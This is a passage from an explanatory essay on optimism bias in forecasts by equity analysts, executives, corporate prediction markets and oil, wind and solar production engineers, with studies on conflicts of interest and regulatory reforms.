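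Malmendier and Shanthikumar used this difference to look for deliberate shading. Underwriters' analysts rated 63% of their companies "buy" or "strong buy", compared with 54% for other analysts, and they took longer to downgrade them. Yet their forecasts of annual profits were, if anything, slightly lower than other analysts' forecasts. To rule out differences between people and companies, Malmendier and Shanthikumar then compared recommendations and forecasts that the same analyst issued for the same company on the same day. When underwriters' analysts were more optimistic in their recommendations, they were more pessimistic in their profit forecasts, a pattern that other analysts did not show.

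By this measure, more than half of all analysts sometimes combined a flattering recommendation with a cautious forecast. The probability that an analyst would do this for a given company was 62% if they had done it for that company before and 49% if they had not. Small investors respond mainly to the recommendation, while large investors study the profit forecast, so an analyst can please the company and attract small buyers without losing the respect of large investors.

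An honest analyst could also combine a "buy" recommendation with a low profit forecast if they expected a poor year followed by rapid growth. The higher growth forecasts that Lin and McNichols found are consistent with this, though Lin and McNichols doubted that such a small difference could explain the recommendations. It would also be odd for honest analysts to hold this combination of views mainly about their employers' clients.

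Even near-term forecasts often start too high. *Why so Much Error in Analysts' Earnings Forecasts?* (Chopra, 1998) found that American forecasts were 11.2% above actual profits at the start of the year and fell steadily during the year. Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki (2004) documented this "walk-down" and linked it to managers guiding analysts towards a figure the company can meet or beat.

Part of the decline occurs because analysts see more of the year's results as it passes, but that alone should bring forecasts down to actual earnings, not below them. Ke and Yu (2006), in *The Effect of Issuing Biased Earnings Forecasts on Analysts' Access to Management*, found that analysts whose forecasts started too high and ended too low were more accurate than others and less likely to lose their jobs. They interpret this pattern as a way to please managers and get better information in return. Their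 data predate Regulation Fair Disclosure, a US rule from 2000 that barred companies from privately giving important information to selected analysts.

The practice continued after that rule. Research publicised by the American Accounting Association in 2019 found that analysts sometimes included good news in their price targets but left it out of their profit forecasts. When an analyst raised the price target, the company was up to 4.2% more likely to beat that analyst's profit forecast for the current quarter.

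Because of the walk-down, a study that uses forecasts from early in the year will find optimism, and one that uses the last forecast before the announcement may find pessimism in the same analysts. Ciccone (2005), in *Trends in analyst earnings forecast properties*, notes that forecasts had become less optimistic, but that many researchers attributed this more to guidance from companies than to better forecasting. The split between recommendations and profit forecasts does not appear in every study. *Equity Underwriting Relationships and Analyst Independence in Europe* reports that European underwriters' analysts were more optimistic about their employers' clients in both.

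### Companies whose profits fall

For investors, a downside scenario is usually a drop in profits, and that is when analysts overestimate most. Stotz (2017), in *An Empirical Study of Financial Analysts Earnings Forecast Accuracy*, compared twelve-month forecasts with results for 7,434 companies in 70 countries from 2003 to 2014. According to LeCompte's summary, *Financial Analysts 25% Optimistic?*, forecasts were 25.3% too high on average, but the median error was only 3.3%. Nearly all the error came from companies whose profits fell. The average overestimate was 7.4% in 2004 and 53.1% in 2008, the year of the financial crisis. Saraoglu (1996), in *An Empirical Investigation of Bias in Analysts' Earnings Forecasts*, found a related pattern in American data from 1984 to 1991, where the bias was more obvious at companies that made losses.

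These figures exaggerate the optimism. Suppose two companies each earned $1.00 a share last year and analysts forecast the same this year. One earns $0.50 and the other $1.50, so the forecasts are right on average. Stotz divides each error by the actual profit, which makes the first forecast 100% too high and the second only 33% too low. On average, the forecasts then appear 33% too high, and most of the error comes from the company whose profits fell. Even without this effect, selecting companies that did badly will always make past forecasts for them look optimistic.

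Gu and Wu raised a deeper objection in 2003, that forecasts can be too high on average without being biased. Profits are often lopsided, because a company can suddenly write off a large investment but rarely gains as much at once. Suppose a company has a 90% chance of earning $1.00 a share and a 10% chance of losing $2.00. The mean is $0.70 but the median is $1.00. An analyst who wants the smallest typical error should forecast $1.00, and over many such companies these forecasts will be 30 cents too high on average. Stotz's American figures fit this pattern, with a median error of zero and a mean of 16.6%.

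Lopsided profits could explain much of the average optimism in profit forecasts, but they cannot explain why underwriters' analysts recommend a company more favorably than other analysts who face the same odds. The $1.00 forecast is a reasonable median, but an investor who sees only that number won't learn of the one-in-ten chance of a heavy loss. Some analysts do add "bull" and "bear" cases to their reports.

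Analysts without banking clients can be optimistic too. Groysberg, Healy and Chapman found in 2008 that analysts at a single investment firm, who wrote only for its own fund managers, made more optimistic profit forecasts than sell-side analysts. But a later study by Groysberg and others, cited by Malmendier and Shanthikumar, found in-house analysts less optimistic than sell-side ones. Together, the findings suggest that analysts tend to be somewhat optimistic even without banking ties, and that those ties mainly affect which companies they favor and in which kinds of forecast.

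### The 2003 settlement and its end

When technology shares collapsed after 2000, regulators investigated the analysts who had recommended them. New York's attorney general published e-mails in which Merrill Lynch analysts privately disparaged shares they were publicly recommending. Investigators naturally publicise the worst cases they find, so these analysts may not be typical.

In April 2003, ten large Wall Street firms agreed to pay $1.4 billion in the Global Research Analyst Settlement, and two more joined in 2004. The firms had to separate research from investment banking, disclose conflicts and help fund independent research. A chaperone had to be present whenever an analyst and a banker communicated.

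Research on the reforms' effects is mixed. Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (2009), found that after the Settlement and related rules, underwriters' analysts were no longer more likely than others to issue optimistic recommendations. They remained reluctant to issue pessimistic ones, and recommendations overall became less informative. Malmendier and Shanthikumar still found more optimistic recommendations from underwriters' analysts between August 2001 and 2008, but that period includes the months before the reforms. Agrawal and Chen found that banking conflicts had a smaller effect after the technology bubble than during it. The reforms may have contributed to this, but banks also had fewer share sales to compete for once the market had fallen.

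The Settlement's restrictions were meant to be temporary, and newer rules gradually addressed the same issues. The most important is Rule 2241, which FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, introduced in 2015. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) consented to end the remaining restrictions on 5 December 2025, according to its *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025), and a federal court in New York later approved the change.

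Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, objected in *The Wall Street Journal* that the decision might make analysts corrupt again, and he especially emphasized the loss of the chaperones. FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook, replied in *Time to Move On*. Rule 2241 bars bankers from reviewing draft research, supervising analysts or influencing their pay, and bars analysts from soliciting banking business. It also covers more than 250 firms that the Settlement did not cover. Firms must keep barriers between research and banking, but they can decide when a chaperone is necessary.

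Both sides cited a 2014 episode in which analysts at several banks improperly solicited work on a planned share sale. Levitt mentioned an analyst at a bank outside the Settlement. Cook pointed out that FINRA also punished banks inside it, so the chaperones had not prevented the misconduct. This shows that the Settlement could fail, but we can't tell how often it worked because nobody can count the conversations that a chaperone discouraged. Cook's point about coverage is stronger, since the Settlement restricted a dozen banks but didn't cover analysts at their competitors.

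Neither set of rules removes the other sources of pressure. Brokers still earn commissions when clients trade, and analysts still want to talk to managers. Cook also warns that fewer analysts now cover smaller companies, as a 2022 study by SEC staff confirmed. The broker mergers suggest that this loss of coverage increases bias as well as reducing the supply of research, because losing an analyst raised optimism most at companies with few analysts left. A rule that makes research more honest could therefore undo some of its own benefit if it also makes research too expensive to produce.

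### Paying for research separately

From January 2018, the European Union's MiFID II rules made fund managers pay for research separately instead of receiving it as part of the price of trading. This weakened the link between research and trading commissions but did not address underwriting fees. In *Should Information Be Sold Separately?* (2021), Guo and Mota found that fewer analysts then covered each company, mainly among large companies, which had started with the most analysts. Less accurate analysts tended to leave, and those who stayed became more accurate.

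The result suggests that some of the research fund managers had received with their trades was not worth buying separately, though greater accuracy does not necessarily mean less optimism. The EU has since relaxed the requirement through a 2024 directive that lets fund managers pay for research and trading together or separately. The directive gave member states until June 2026 to write the change into national law.

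## Downside scenarios that are written down but given little weight

Since January 2007, Morgan Stanley has required its share analysts to publish three values for a company's shares a year ahead: an optimistic "bull" case, a pessimistic "bear" case and a base case between them, which is normally also the price target. The bank had used the format in Europe since 2003, when regulators were scrutinising Wall Street research. According to *Subjective Expectations for Variance and Skewness* (Chen, Li and Yang, 2025), the bank wanted to avoid the "false precision" of a single figure and to stand out to fund managers. It also tied analysts' evaluations and pay to the format, so part of their pay rewarded them for describing bad outcomes.

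### Reading a probability from three prices

The analysts usually give a value for each case but no probability. Chen and colleagues infer one by pretending that the shares will end the year at either the bull value or the bear value, and that the target is the average of the two, weighted by their chances:

p·Bull + (1 − p)·Bear = Target

Here p is the chance of the bull case. Rearranging gives p = (Target − Bear) ÷ (Bull − Bear). This is also the target's position on a scale from 0 at the bear value to 1 at the bull value.

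*Vintage Values 2024* (Weaver, 2023), a Morgan Stanley list of recommended shares, gives Alphabet a bear value of $95, a target of $155 and a bull value of $200. The target is $60 above the bear value in a range of $105, so p, the weight on the bull value, is 0.57. The analyst never stated that figure, and the remaining 0.43 isn't a realistic estimate of the chance that Alphabet would end the year at exactly $95. The only probabilities in the report come from the prices of options, contracts whose value depends on how far a share moves, and the table gives them for three of the recommended companies.

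| Company | Share price | Bear | Target | Bull | p | Chance of ending below bear | Chance of ending above target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $134.46 | $95 | $155 | $200 | 0.57 | 12.2% | 36.9% |
| Amazon | $135.36 | $90 | $175 | $245 | 0.55 | 11.0% | 22.2% |
| AbbVie | $145.61 | $87 | $189 | $272 | 0.55 | 4.3% | 11.5% |

By these figures, all three companies were more likely to miss the target than to reach it. Option prices somewhat overstate the chance of bad outcomes because investors pay extra for protection against losses, but correcting for this would hardly raise AbbVie's chance of reaching the target from 11.5% to 50%.

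These reports are also atypical, because a committee picked the 15 companies from more than 50 that the analysts had suggested, with close attention to how the bull and bear values compared. Picking shares this way favours those whose analysts were too hopeful, just as a developer who chooses the highest wind forecast favours forecasts that are too high. The previous year's list nevertheless returned 19.5%, about 9.4 percentage points more than the S&P 500.

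### Informative ranges and hopeful targets

Several studies suggest that the gap between bull and bear values contains information about risk. Joos, Piotroski and Srinivasan (2016) found in *Can Analysts Assess Fundamental Risk and Valuation Uncertainty?* that a wider gap went with larger errors in analysts' valuations and larger changes in the companies' underlying businesses.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the ranges were wide enough, using 22,162 Morgan Stanley reports on 1,537 companies from 2007 to 2016. They calculated the variance of returns implied by each set of three prices (variance is the standard deviation squared). For Alphabet it would be about 14%, a standard deviation of 37%. The implied variance averaged 17.8% across all the reports, and the actual variance afterwards averaged 18.6%. Option prices implied 21.2%, which was too high, as expected if investors pay extra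 for protection.

That is a much better result than the financial officers achieved with the S&P 500, but it doesn't prove that the bear values were low enough, because a range can have the right width and still sit too high. The bear case is also milder than a worst case. When p is near one half, this method places the bear value about one standard deviation below the average outcome, and on a bell curve about one outcome in six falls lower than that.

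The researchers also tested whether the analysts could predict crashes, defined as falls of more than 20% within a year. If the bear value was less than 20% below the current price, they assumed that the analyst saw no chance of a crash. Otherwise they used 1 − p as the analyst's estimate. When that estimate was one standard deviation higher, a crash was 4.4 percentage points more likely. The figure fell to 1.2 points once they allowed for option prices and other known warning signs, so the analysts' estimates added only a little information to those signs.

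The price targets have a worse record. *The Best of All Possible Worlds* (Piotroski and Joos, 2015) studied where analysts placed the target within their own range. Suppose two analysts set a target of $155 for shares priced at $134, and both give a bear value of $95. If one gives a bull value of $200, that target is 57% of the way from the bear value to the bull value. If the other gives $260, it is 36% of the way. Both forecast the same gain, but the first analyst's forecast requires an outcome closer to the bull case. Among analysts who expected shares to rise, targets nearer the bull value were followed by lower returns and more disappointing valuations. Among those who expected a fall, the target's position predicted neither.

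Together, these results suggest that the analysts could describe the downside and that much of their optimism was in the headline target. A target close to the bull value could instead reflect a real imbalance in the company's risks. Piotroski and Joos could not at first separate the two explanations, but they later concluded that the target's position looked more like optimism than information about lopsided risks. In the 2016 study, lopsided ranges predicted lopsided valuation errors but not changes in the companies' businesses, which also suggests that something other than business risk affected where the analysts put the target.

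Analysts' ranges are not completely separate from their optimistic targets. *Looking under the hood* (Bochkay and Joos, 2017) reports that analysts' forecasts of risk lack the bias found in their central forecasts, but that the ranges narrow when the tone of a company's earnings call is more positive. This may be because the company really is safer, but it may also be because managers can persuade analysts to raise the bear case a little.

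None of these studies compares the bank's own clients with other companies, so they show where the optimism enters but not whether money causes it. Money is plausibly part of the cause, given the evidence on underwriters' analysts, but analysts who are sincerely enthusiastic about a company could also set their targets closer to the bull value.

### Does writing a bear case improve the target?

Having to describe how things could go wrong might lead an analyst to set a more sober target. Or the bear case might protect the analyst from blame, since an analyst whose target proves far too high can point out that the price stayed within the published range. Hashim and Strong, in *Do formal risk assessments improve analysts' target price accuracy?*, tested both ideas on 7,692 reports from 2008 and 2009. Morgan Stanley wrote three-quarters of the reports that included bull and bear values, although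 some of its reports lacked them despite the rule requiring them.

They first compared reports by analysts who used the format for some companies but not for others. When these analysts included the two cases, the errors in their targets, measured against the current share price, were 24.0 percentage points smaller. Some of that gap could be because those companies were easier to value. Analysts who never used the format also had smaller errors on them, by 12.4 points. The difference between the two gaps, 11.6 points, is the estimated benefit of writing the cases down. The average error with the cases was 48.9%, so without them it would have been about 60%.

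The benefit is useful, but an error of 49% is still very large, and the sample covers two exceptionally turbulent years. The method also cannot fully rule out that analysts wrote bull and bear cases for the companies they had studied hardest. There were signs of the other motive too. Analysts were more likely to include the cases when their bank had recently helped the company raise money, and those who did seldom set a target below the current share price, even though their bear cases described a fall.

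### Scenarios without probabilities

Many companies write downside scenarios for their own use, often with a method associated with the oil company Shell. In the early 1970s, Shell's planners, led by Pierre Wack, told managers how oil-producing countries might restrict supply and force up prices. In October 1973 Arab producers cut supply, and within months the price of oil had roughly quadrupled. Shell is widely thought to have adapted faster than its competitors, although much of this account comes from the planners themselves.

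In a typical exercise, planners ask managers what worries them and separate nearly certain trends from uncertain ones. They choose the few uncertainties that matter most to the business and write two to four consistent accounts of the future around them. The managers then check how their plans would fare in each and agree on early signs that it is coming true.

Scenario planners often leave out probabilities on purpose, because managers might treat the scenario labelled most likely as the forecast and ignore the rest. Offering three scenarios can have the same effect, since people tend to settle on the middle one, which is the headline case in a Morgan Stanley report. Detailed scenarios are also hard to assign sensible probabilities, because the chance that events will follow any one of them exactly is close to zero, and a handful of them cannot cover everything that might happen.

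But a company has to weigh its scenarios somehow when it decides whether to invest. Suppose a new factory would earn $100 million in normal conditions and lose $200 million in a slump. It makes money on average only if the chance of a slump is below one in three. Managers who approve the factory are acting as if the chance is lower than that, even if they never write down a figure. Unless they do, nobody can challenge their assumption beforehand or check afterwards whether slumps came more often than they expected.

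Words are a poor substitute for numerical probabilities. Eaton Vance, an investment firm, notes that analysts often avoid probabilities and use phrases such as "real possibility", which readers interpret in very different ways. Every member of a board could agree that a downside scenario is a "real possibility" without sharing a view of how much to spend on protection. The scenarios that oil companies publish raise further questions, because the companies have an interest in how readers weigh them.

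### Finance chiefs' ranges

When executives have to put numbers on the downside, they tend to make it too mild. The survey of American financial officers is useful here because no customer pays for the answers. Its ranges for the S&P 500 were far too narrow. In 13,346 of its forecasts from 2001 to 2011, Ben-David and colleagues found that the actual return fell below the low estimate 30.5% of the time and above the high estimate 33.2% of the time.

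The almost even split suggests overprecision more than optimism. The executives' ranges were roughly a third as wide as they should have been, and on a bell curve, ranges that narrow would leave about 33% of outcomes on each side. Their average low estimate was a loss of 2.7%, but historically one year in ten had brought a loss greater than 13.4%.

Executives lowered their low estimates when markets were more uncertain, but not by enough, so the estimates understated the downside most at those times. In the more uncertain half of the surveys, 40.8% of returns fell below the low estimate, about four times as many as there should have been.

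Finance chiefs seem to give overly narrow ranges for their own companies as well as for the S&P 500, which they don't control and may not be experts on. Their ranges for returns on their own projects were very narrow compared with how much their companies' returns had varied. Executives who gave narrower ranges for the market also tended to give narrower ones for their projects, and their companies invested and borrowed more. Ben-David and colleagues do not claim that overprecision caused the borrowing. Only 5% to 8% of those invited usually answered the survey, though the researchers found no evidence that overconfident executives were more likely to reply.

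### Employees' bets at Google, Ford and Koch

Bad news inside a company can also fail to reach senior managers, because employees may suffer for reporting it. A prediction market gives employees another way to share what they know, by trading contracts that pay out if an event happens. The price serves as an estimate of the event's probability, so if a contract that pays $1 trades at 70 cents, the estimated chance is about 70%.

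Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, studied markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries (unnamed in the version published in 2015). Google's employees traded mainly on whether the company would meet its quarterly goals, using an artificial currency that bought tickets in a prize draw. Contracts on outcomes good for Google were overpriced on average, so the market was optimistic.

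That optimism was concentrated in questions about whether projects would finish on time, which employees could influence and which might reflect on them. On outside events, the bias was toward pessimism. Team members and their friends made about a tenth of the trades and were more likely to bet on success. They may have wanted to impress their managers, since prices appeared on the company's internal home page.

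But some of the optimism looks sincere. New employees were more optimistic than experienced ones, perhaps because they mistook deadlines for predictions. Google advised staff to set goals that they would meet only about 65% of the time. Prices for good outcomes also rose by 3 to 4 percentage points when Google's shares rose 2%, and the effect vanished within days, which looks more like a passing mood than a deliberate attempt to please managers. The optimism faded between 2005 and 2007 as traders gained experience and the less successful ones dropped out.

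At Ford, employees traded on whether focus groups would like proposed car features, and they were far too optimistic about features that divided opinion. Koch's traders, a small, hand-picked group, bet on topics like commodity prices, unemployment and elections, and showed almost no consistent bias. The contrast with Google suggests that optimism depends partly on whether forecasters can influence the outcome. But Koch's traders also averaged 220 trades each, compared with 48 at Google and 10 at Ford, so practice may also explain some of the difference.

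No outside customer paid for any of these forecasts, but employees still had reasons to care how managers received them. A company that blames people for bad news can put much the same pressure on them as a client who pays for good news.

### Whether foresight improves decisions

The prediction markets were at least more accurate than the alternatives. At Ford, the market's weekly sales forecasts had a mean squared error 25% lower than those of the company's expert, whose forecasts guided production. The comparison covers only six vehicle models over 13 weeks, and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The markets at Google and Koch were also more accurate than the estimates in-house experts had supplied when setting up the contracts.

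It is harder to show that better forecasts led to better decisions. Ford announced that it had left out a bicycle carrier and a built-in vacuum cleaner partly because of the trading, but nobody knows how those features would have sold. At Google, a senior executive told staff that traders had foreseen the company's repeated failure to fill an important post. Managers then changed their plans for the new team, and the company made the hire the next quarter. The pessimistic traders seem to have helped, though managers who had failed for six quarters might have changed their plans anyway.

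Much of the evidence for the value of corporate foresight consists of managers' opinions. Koch's organiser, for example, believed that trading taught colleagues to think in probabilities and improved the rest of their work. That may be true, but people who have spent months on an exercise have a motive to believe it was worthwhile, and sellers of such exercises benefit from collecting their praise.

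Comparing the profits of companies that do and don't practise foresight would not settle the question, because well-run companies may be more likely both to invest in foresight and to make money. Foresight could then be a sign of good management and contribute little to profits. A stronger test would be to assign the exercise to some of a company's divisions at random and compare their decisions with those of the other divisions.

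## Production forecasts used to finance oil, wind and solar projects

Before a bank lends money for a wind farm, it wants an estimate of how much electricity the farm will produce, including in a bad year. Oil companies make similar forecasts before they develop a field. Unlike most corporate scenarios, these forecasts give probabilities for the low figures, and meters later record what the project produced.

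### How engineers make the forecasts

To forecast a wind farm's output, engineers measure the wind at the site, often for several years, and use longer weather records to judge whether those years were typical. They estimate the wind speed at the height of the turbines and work out how much electricity each turbine would generate. They add up the turbines' output and subtract expected losses from breakdowns, ice, electrical resistance and wakes (the slower air behind each turbine) to get the central estimate. They also estimate the uncertainty of each step, combine the uncertainties into one standard deviation and use a bell curve to calculate low estimates.

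A wind project's developer either forecasts its production itself or hires outside engineers to do it, according to *Wind Plant Preconstruction Energy Estimates* (Clifton, Smith and Fields, 2016). The industry calls these outside engineers "independent engineers" because they have no financial stake in the project, but the developer is still their client.

Different investors look at different low figures. The table shows typical practice in the United States, as described by Clifton and colleagues, for a wind farm with a central estimate of 100 units a year. The calculations use an uncertainty of 7.5% for long-term output and 10.5% for a single year. These are the averages that engineers stated in the forecasts Hammond and Simley (2026) collected for *Biases in preconstruction estimates of wind plant annual energy production*.

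| Investor | Period | Stated chance of falling below | Low figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner who keeps the farm | Average over 20 years | 1 in 10 | 90 |
| Investor who receives tax credits | Average over 10 years | 1 in 20 | 88 |
| Lender | Any single year | 1 in 100 | 76 |

Small forecast errors matter a lot to owners because loan payments come first. Suppose a farm is forecast to earn $100 million a year, of which $20 million covers running costs, $60 million repays the loan, and the remaining $20 million goes to the owner. If output is 6% below forecast, the owner loses $6 million, or 30% of that income, while the lender still receives every payment. A developer who plans to keep the farm therefore has good reason to want an accurate forecast, but one who plans to sell it has less, because the buyer will bear the shortfall.

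Solar forecasts combine weather records with a model of the panels and inverters. The company operating an oil field usually makes its own forecast. No outside customer pays for it, but the project team needs its managers' approval, and a high forecast makes that easier to get.

### Norwegian oil fields

Oil companies rarely publish their production forecasts, but Norway requires companies to file them with the government. Bratvold and colleagues obtained confidential access to the forecasts that companies made when they decided to invest. Of the 85 oil and gas fields that Norway approved between 1995 and 2017, 56 had usable oil data, and 32 had enough data for the main test, which covers the first four years of production.

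Of these 32 fields, 27 (84%) produced less than the central estimate and 19 (59%) produced less than the low estimate. Another 10 (31%) fell inside the stated range, and the other 3 exceeded the high estimate. With sound forecasts, about 3 fields would have fallen below the low estimate and about 26 would have fallen inside the range. If outcomes follow a bell curve, these counts imply that the ranges were about two-fifths as wide as they should have been and that their centres were about 0.8 standard deviations too high. About 30% of the fields produced less than half of the central estimate.

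Investors did worse than these figures suggest, because the comparison leaves out late starts. The average Norwegian project began producing 202 days behind schedule, but Bratvold and colleagues shifted each forecast to start in the year production began. The fields did produce more than forecast from the sixth year onwards, and by the twentieth their total output had almost caught up with the forecast total. But most of the fields that caught up needed new wells or other spending outside the original plan, and oil produced a decade late is worth less to an investor.

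The 59% figure is probably too high, for two reasons. Early official guidelines did not specify the probability that production would fall below the low estimate, so some companies may have used a probability higher than one in ten. The researchers also calculated a four-year range by adding the yearly variances, which assumes that forecast errors in different years are unrelated. A reservoir that produces less than forecast in one year is likely to do so in the others, so the calculated range is probably too narrow.

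If the errors in four similar years moved together perfectly, the correct four-year range would be twice as wide, and the same bell-curve calculation would put about 38% of the fields below the low estimate. *Field Features Do Not Explain Greenfield Production Forecasting Bias* (Nesvold and Bratvold, 2022), a later study of 71 fields, used the companies' own multi-year ranges and found a similar share, somewhat above 40%, which is still about four times what it should be.

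### Bad luck, honest mistakes or deception

Bratvold and colleagues considered whether bad luck could explain the shortfalls, and it almost certainly cannot. If each field had an even chance of beating its central estimate, the chance of 27 or more out of 32 falling short would be about 1 in 18,000. The fields shared suppliers and some geology, so their results were not fully independent, but a shared misfortune would have had to last through two decades of approvals.

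Honest optimism fits the results well. People who plan a project tend to focus on its features rather than on how similar projects turned out. A team may see no reason why its wells should be late or its reservoir unusually fractured, and so allow too little for problems that most fields have in some form.

Forecasts don't seem to have improved with experience, even though the yearly number of papers on probabilistic production forecasting grew by more than 600% between 1995 and 2017. The smoothed average production of newly approved fields went from about 51% below forecast in 1996 to 7% above in 2008, then back to 51% below in 2017. The 2017 figure is uncertain because fields approved from 2015 onwards had at most three years of production to measure. Bratvold and colleagues accept that a failure to improve could come from self-deception or deliberate deception. The financial officers in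 the S&P 500 survey also learned very little from their forecasting errors.

The main evidence for deception is a link with the oil price. When oil is cheap, a field has to produce more to be profitable, so a team that wants approval has more reason to inflate its forecast. Bratvold and colleagues compared the smoothed average shortfall with the price of Brent crude oil. The price in the year of approval explained only 5% of the variation, while the price three years earlier explained 57%. Lower prices were followed by more optimistic forecasts.

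The 57% figure greatly overstates the link. The smoothing averages each year with the years around it, and two series that both drift slowly will often appear related by chance. Trying several delays also makes it easier to find a good match. A three-year delay also fits the theory poorly, unless teams settle their forecasts long before they seek approval.

The optimizer's curse could produce the same link without deception, because when oil is cheap, only fields with very high forecasts look profitable enough to develop. In the later study, neither the oil price nor any of 15 other features reliably predicted the bias. Small fields also tend to be less profitable, so teams should be more tempted to exaggerate how much these will produce, but Bratvold and colleagues saw no sign that forecasts for large fields were less biased. This is only weak evidence against deception, because each group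 contained few fields.

The Norwegian data leave little doubt that companies gave the downside too little weight. The data are much weaker evidence that financial interest was the cause, because every forecast came from a company that wanted to develop the field, so there are no disinterested forecasts for comparison.

### Wind farms

Hammond and Simley, who work at a US government laboratory, compared forecasts with actual production for 94 wind farms in six countries. The farms' owners supplied 115 forecasts, from 19 named consultancies and some unnamed ones, and a combined 707 years of production records.

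A few calm years can make an accurate forecast look too high, so the researchers estimated how each farm's monthly output varied with the weather. They then used 10 to 20 years of weather records to calculate what each farm would produce in typical conditions. After they removed five extreme cases whose output bore little relation to the weather records, this weather-adjusted output was 6.6% to 7.4% below the central estimate, depending on which farms and years they included. An earlier study from the same laboratory, *Understanding Biases in Pre-Construction Estimates* (2018), put the shortfall at 5.5% at best. Allowing for curtailment, when a grid operator tells a farm to produce less, reduced it to between 3.5% and 4.5%.

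The low estimates were also too high. Output should have exceeded them nine times in ten, but long-term output did so only about two times in three, and single-year output about three times in four.

Lowering every forecast by 7% would not be enough to fix this, because the forecast ranges were also too narrow. The engineers' stated long-term uncertainty averaged 7.5%, but their errors had a standard deviation of 11.4% to 13.1%. If those errors followed a bell curve, about a fifth of outcomes would have fallen below the low estimates even if the central estimates had been right on average. The central estimates were too high as well, so an owner who planned for a one-in-ten risk was taking a much larger one.

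Hammond and Simley found no meaningful difference between consultancies (p = 0.73, so chance could easily produce the differences they saw). That counts against a few unscrupulous firms having caused the bias, although many of the firms had only a handful of farms in the data. Faulty methods shared across the industry would explain the bias, but so would commercial pressure, since these consultancies all depend on developers for work.

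### When consultancies check their own forecasts

Consultancies report much better results when they check their own forecasts. In Bureau Veritas' *Wind Energy Resource Assessment Benchmark*, 31 projects produced an average of 98.8% of the forecast. But the company made those forecasts by applying its current methods to past projects, so investors had not relied on them when they paid for the projects. A firm that already knows the results can also keep adjusting its method until it fits them. The current methods may well be better, but a fair test would use them to forecast the output of wind farms that haven't been built yet, then compare the forecasts with what the farms produce.

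*An overview of wind-energy-production prediction bias, losses, and uncertainties* (Lee and Fields, 2021) reviewed more than 150 sources and found that the average bias was shrinking towards zero. Hammond and Simley put the recent bias in that review at 1% to 2%. Many of the sources were presentations at industry conferences, where firms decide which results to show. When one study gave several errors for the same year, Lee and Fields kept the one closest to zero, reasoning that it represented the best current practice. This understates the typical forecast's error, although it is a reasonable way to find out what the best methods can achieve.

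Hammond and Simley's own data show less progress. The shortfall was slightly smaller for farms that opened in 2011 or later, after the industry had revised its methods, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

*An independent analysis of bias sources and variability*, by Todd, Optis and colleagues, collected forecasts from eight consultancies for 10 wind farms that were already operating. Each consultancy received the same wind measurements and site details that would have been available before construction. No developer's loan depended on the forecasts, so the exercise comes closer to separating them from the influence of fees. The 68 forecasts were 1.2% too low on average.

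These forecasts may have been unbiased on average for reasons other than the developer not paying for them. The average was accurate because large errors cancelled out. The consultancies overestimated the energy at the turbines by 3.9%, then subtracted about 5 percentage points too much for later losses. The researchers had also chosen farms on relatively simple terrain, and the consultancies probably used newer methods than those behind many of Hammond and Simley's forecasts. The consultancies also knew that someone would check their work. It would be better to compare these forecasts with those the same consultancies sold to developers of the same farms.

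The exercise did show how much a developer could gain by choosing among consultancies, whose central estimates for some farms differed by as much as 16% even though they all had the same data. Todd and colleagues also warn that consultancies validating their own forecasts may favour evidence that confirms their methods or choose projects that suit them.

### Solar plants and the company that insures them

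Solar plants produce 5% to 8% less than their central estimates, according to *Quantifying Losses and Failure Rates in Large-Scale PV Fleets* (Fregosi, 2026), a presentation for the non-profit research institute EPRI. The presentation takes this range from earlier work by the risk-management company kWh Analytics, the engineering firm DNV and others.

kWh Analytics obtained data from 10 of the 15 largest owners of American solar plants, covering 30% of the country's operating capacity. In the company's account, Matsui (2020), in *Overestimation of solar output*, reports that projects produced 6.3% less than forecast after adjusting for weather. Only about the best quarter reached their central estimates, compared with roughly a fifth in the wind study and a sixth of the Norwegian oil fields. The worst quarter missed by more than 10%.

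kWh Analytics has a commercial interest in this finding. It helps insurers sell the Solar Revenue Put, which pays out when a plant produces less than a guaranteed amount. PV Tech's *US solar asset underperformance and the impact on equity investors*, an article promoting the product, blamed "aggressive P50 estimates" for disappointing returns and put the assets insured at more than $3 billion. kWh Analytics also sells reports that compare a plant's forecast with the results of similar plants. Both products seem more useful when investors are worried about developers' forecasts.

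But a business that insures output also needs to know how much plants produce, because its insurers pay if it overestimates. Matsui also cites a finding by DNV, then called DNV GL, that forecasts were 3% to 5% too high after adjusting for weather. DNV works as an independent engineer, so it has less reason than an insurance business to make the profession look bad. DNV's lower range is a cautious estimate of the bias, but still large enough to hurt owners.

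Some of the company's later claims are harder to weigh. According to PV Tech's *Built solar assets are ‘chronically underperforming’ and modules degrading faster than expected*, kWh Analytics found projects "chronically underperforming" even the level of output they should fall below only one time in a hundred. If this were common, it would be a far worse failure than a 6.3% average shortfall, but "chronically" doesn't specify how often it happened.

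Some plants' results also match their forecasts. Chaudhari (2026) describes a plant in the eastern United States that reached its central estimate in 8 of 16 years and its low estimate in 14, almost exactly as often as expected. This is only one plant, though, and Chaudhari uses it to show how to check and tune a model, so the estimates may differ from those the original investors saw.

### Curtailment, wakes and broken equipment

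Curtailment explains less of these shortfalls than one might expect. Hammond and Simley added curtailed energy back before comparing output with forecasts, and PV Tech's *‘A troubling reality’* reports that kWh Analytics' shortfall figure also excludes curtailment by utilities. Investors who lose income to curtailment are therefore worse off than these figures imply.

Many forecasters also left out the risk of curtailment. Of 36 wind forecasts with figures for curtailment losses, 31 assumed none, and many forecasters stated that they did not consider orders from the grid operator to cut output.

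Wakes from neighbouring farms may explain some of the wind shortfall. If another company builds turbines upwind, the original farm produces less than its engineers expected. Hammond and Simley could not remove this effect from their results. They did find that forecasters underestimated losses from breakdowns and other downtime by an average of about 1 percentage point, a small part of the total shortfall.

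Equipment seems to matter more at solar plants. Fregosi estimates inverter downtime at about 3.3%, with a range of 1.8% to 4.8% because of missing data. The plants' performance also declined by about 0.7% a year, and preliminary figures suggest that trackers, the motors that turn panels to follow the sun, typically worked only 90% to 95% of the time. Forecasters already allow for some of these losses, so only the excess counts towards the shortfall. Routine failures don't excuse a bad forecast, because engineers can learn from other plants how often inverters break.

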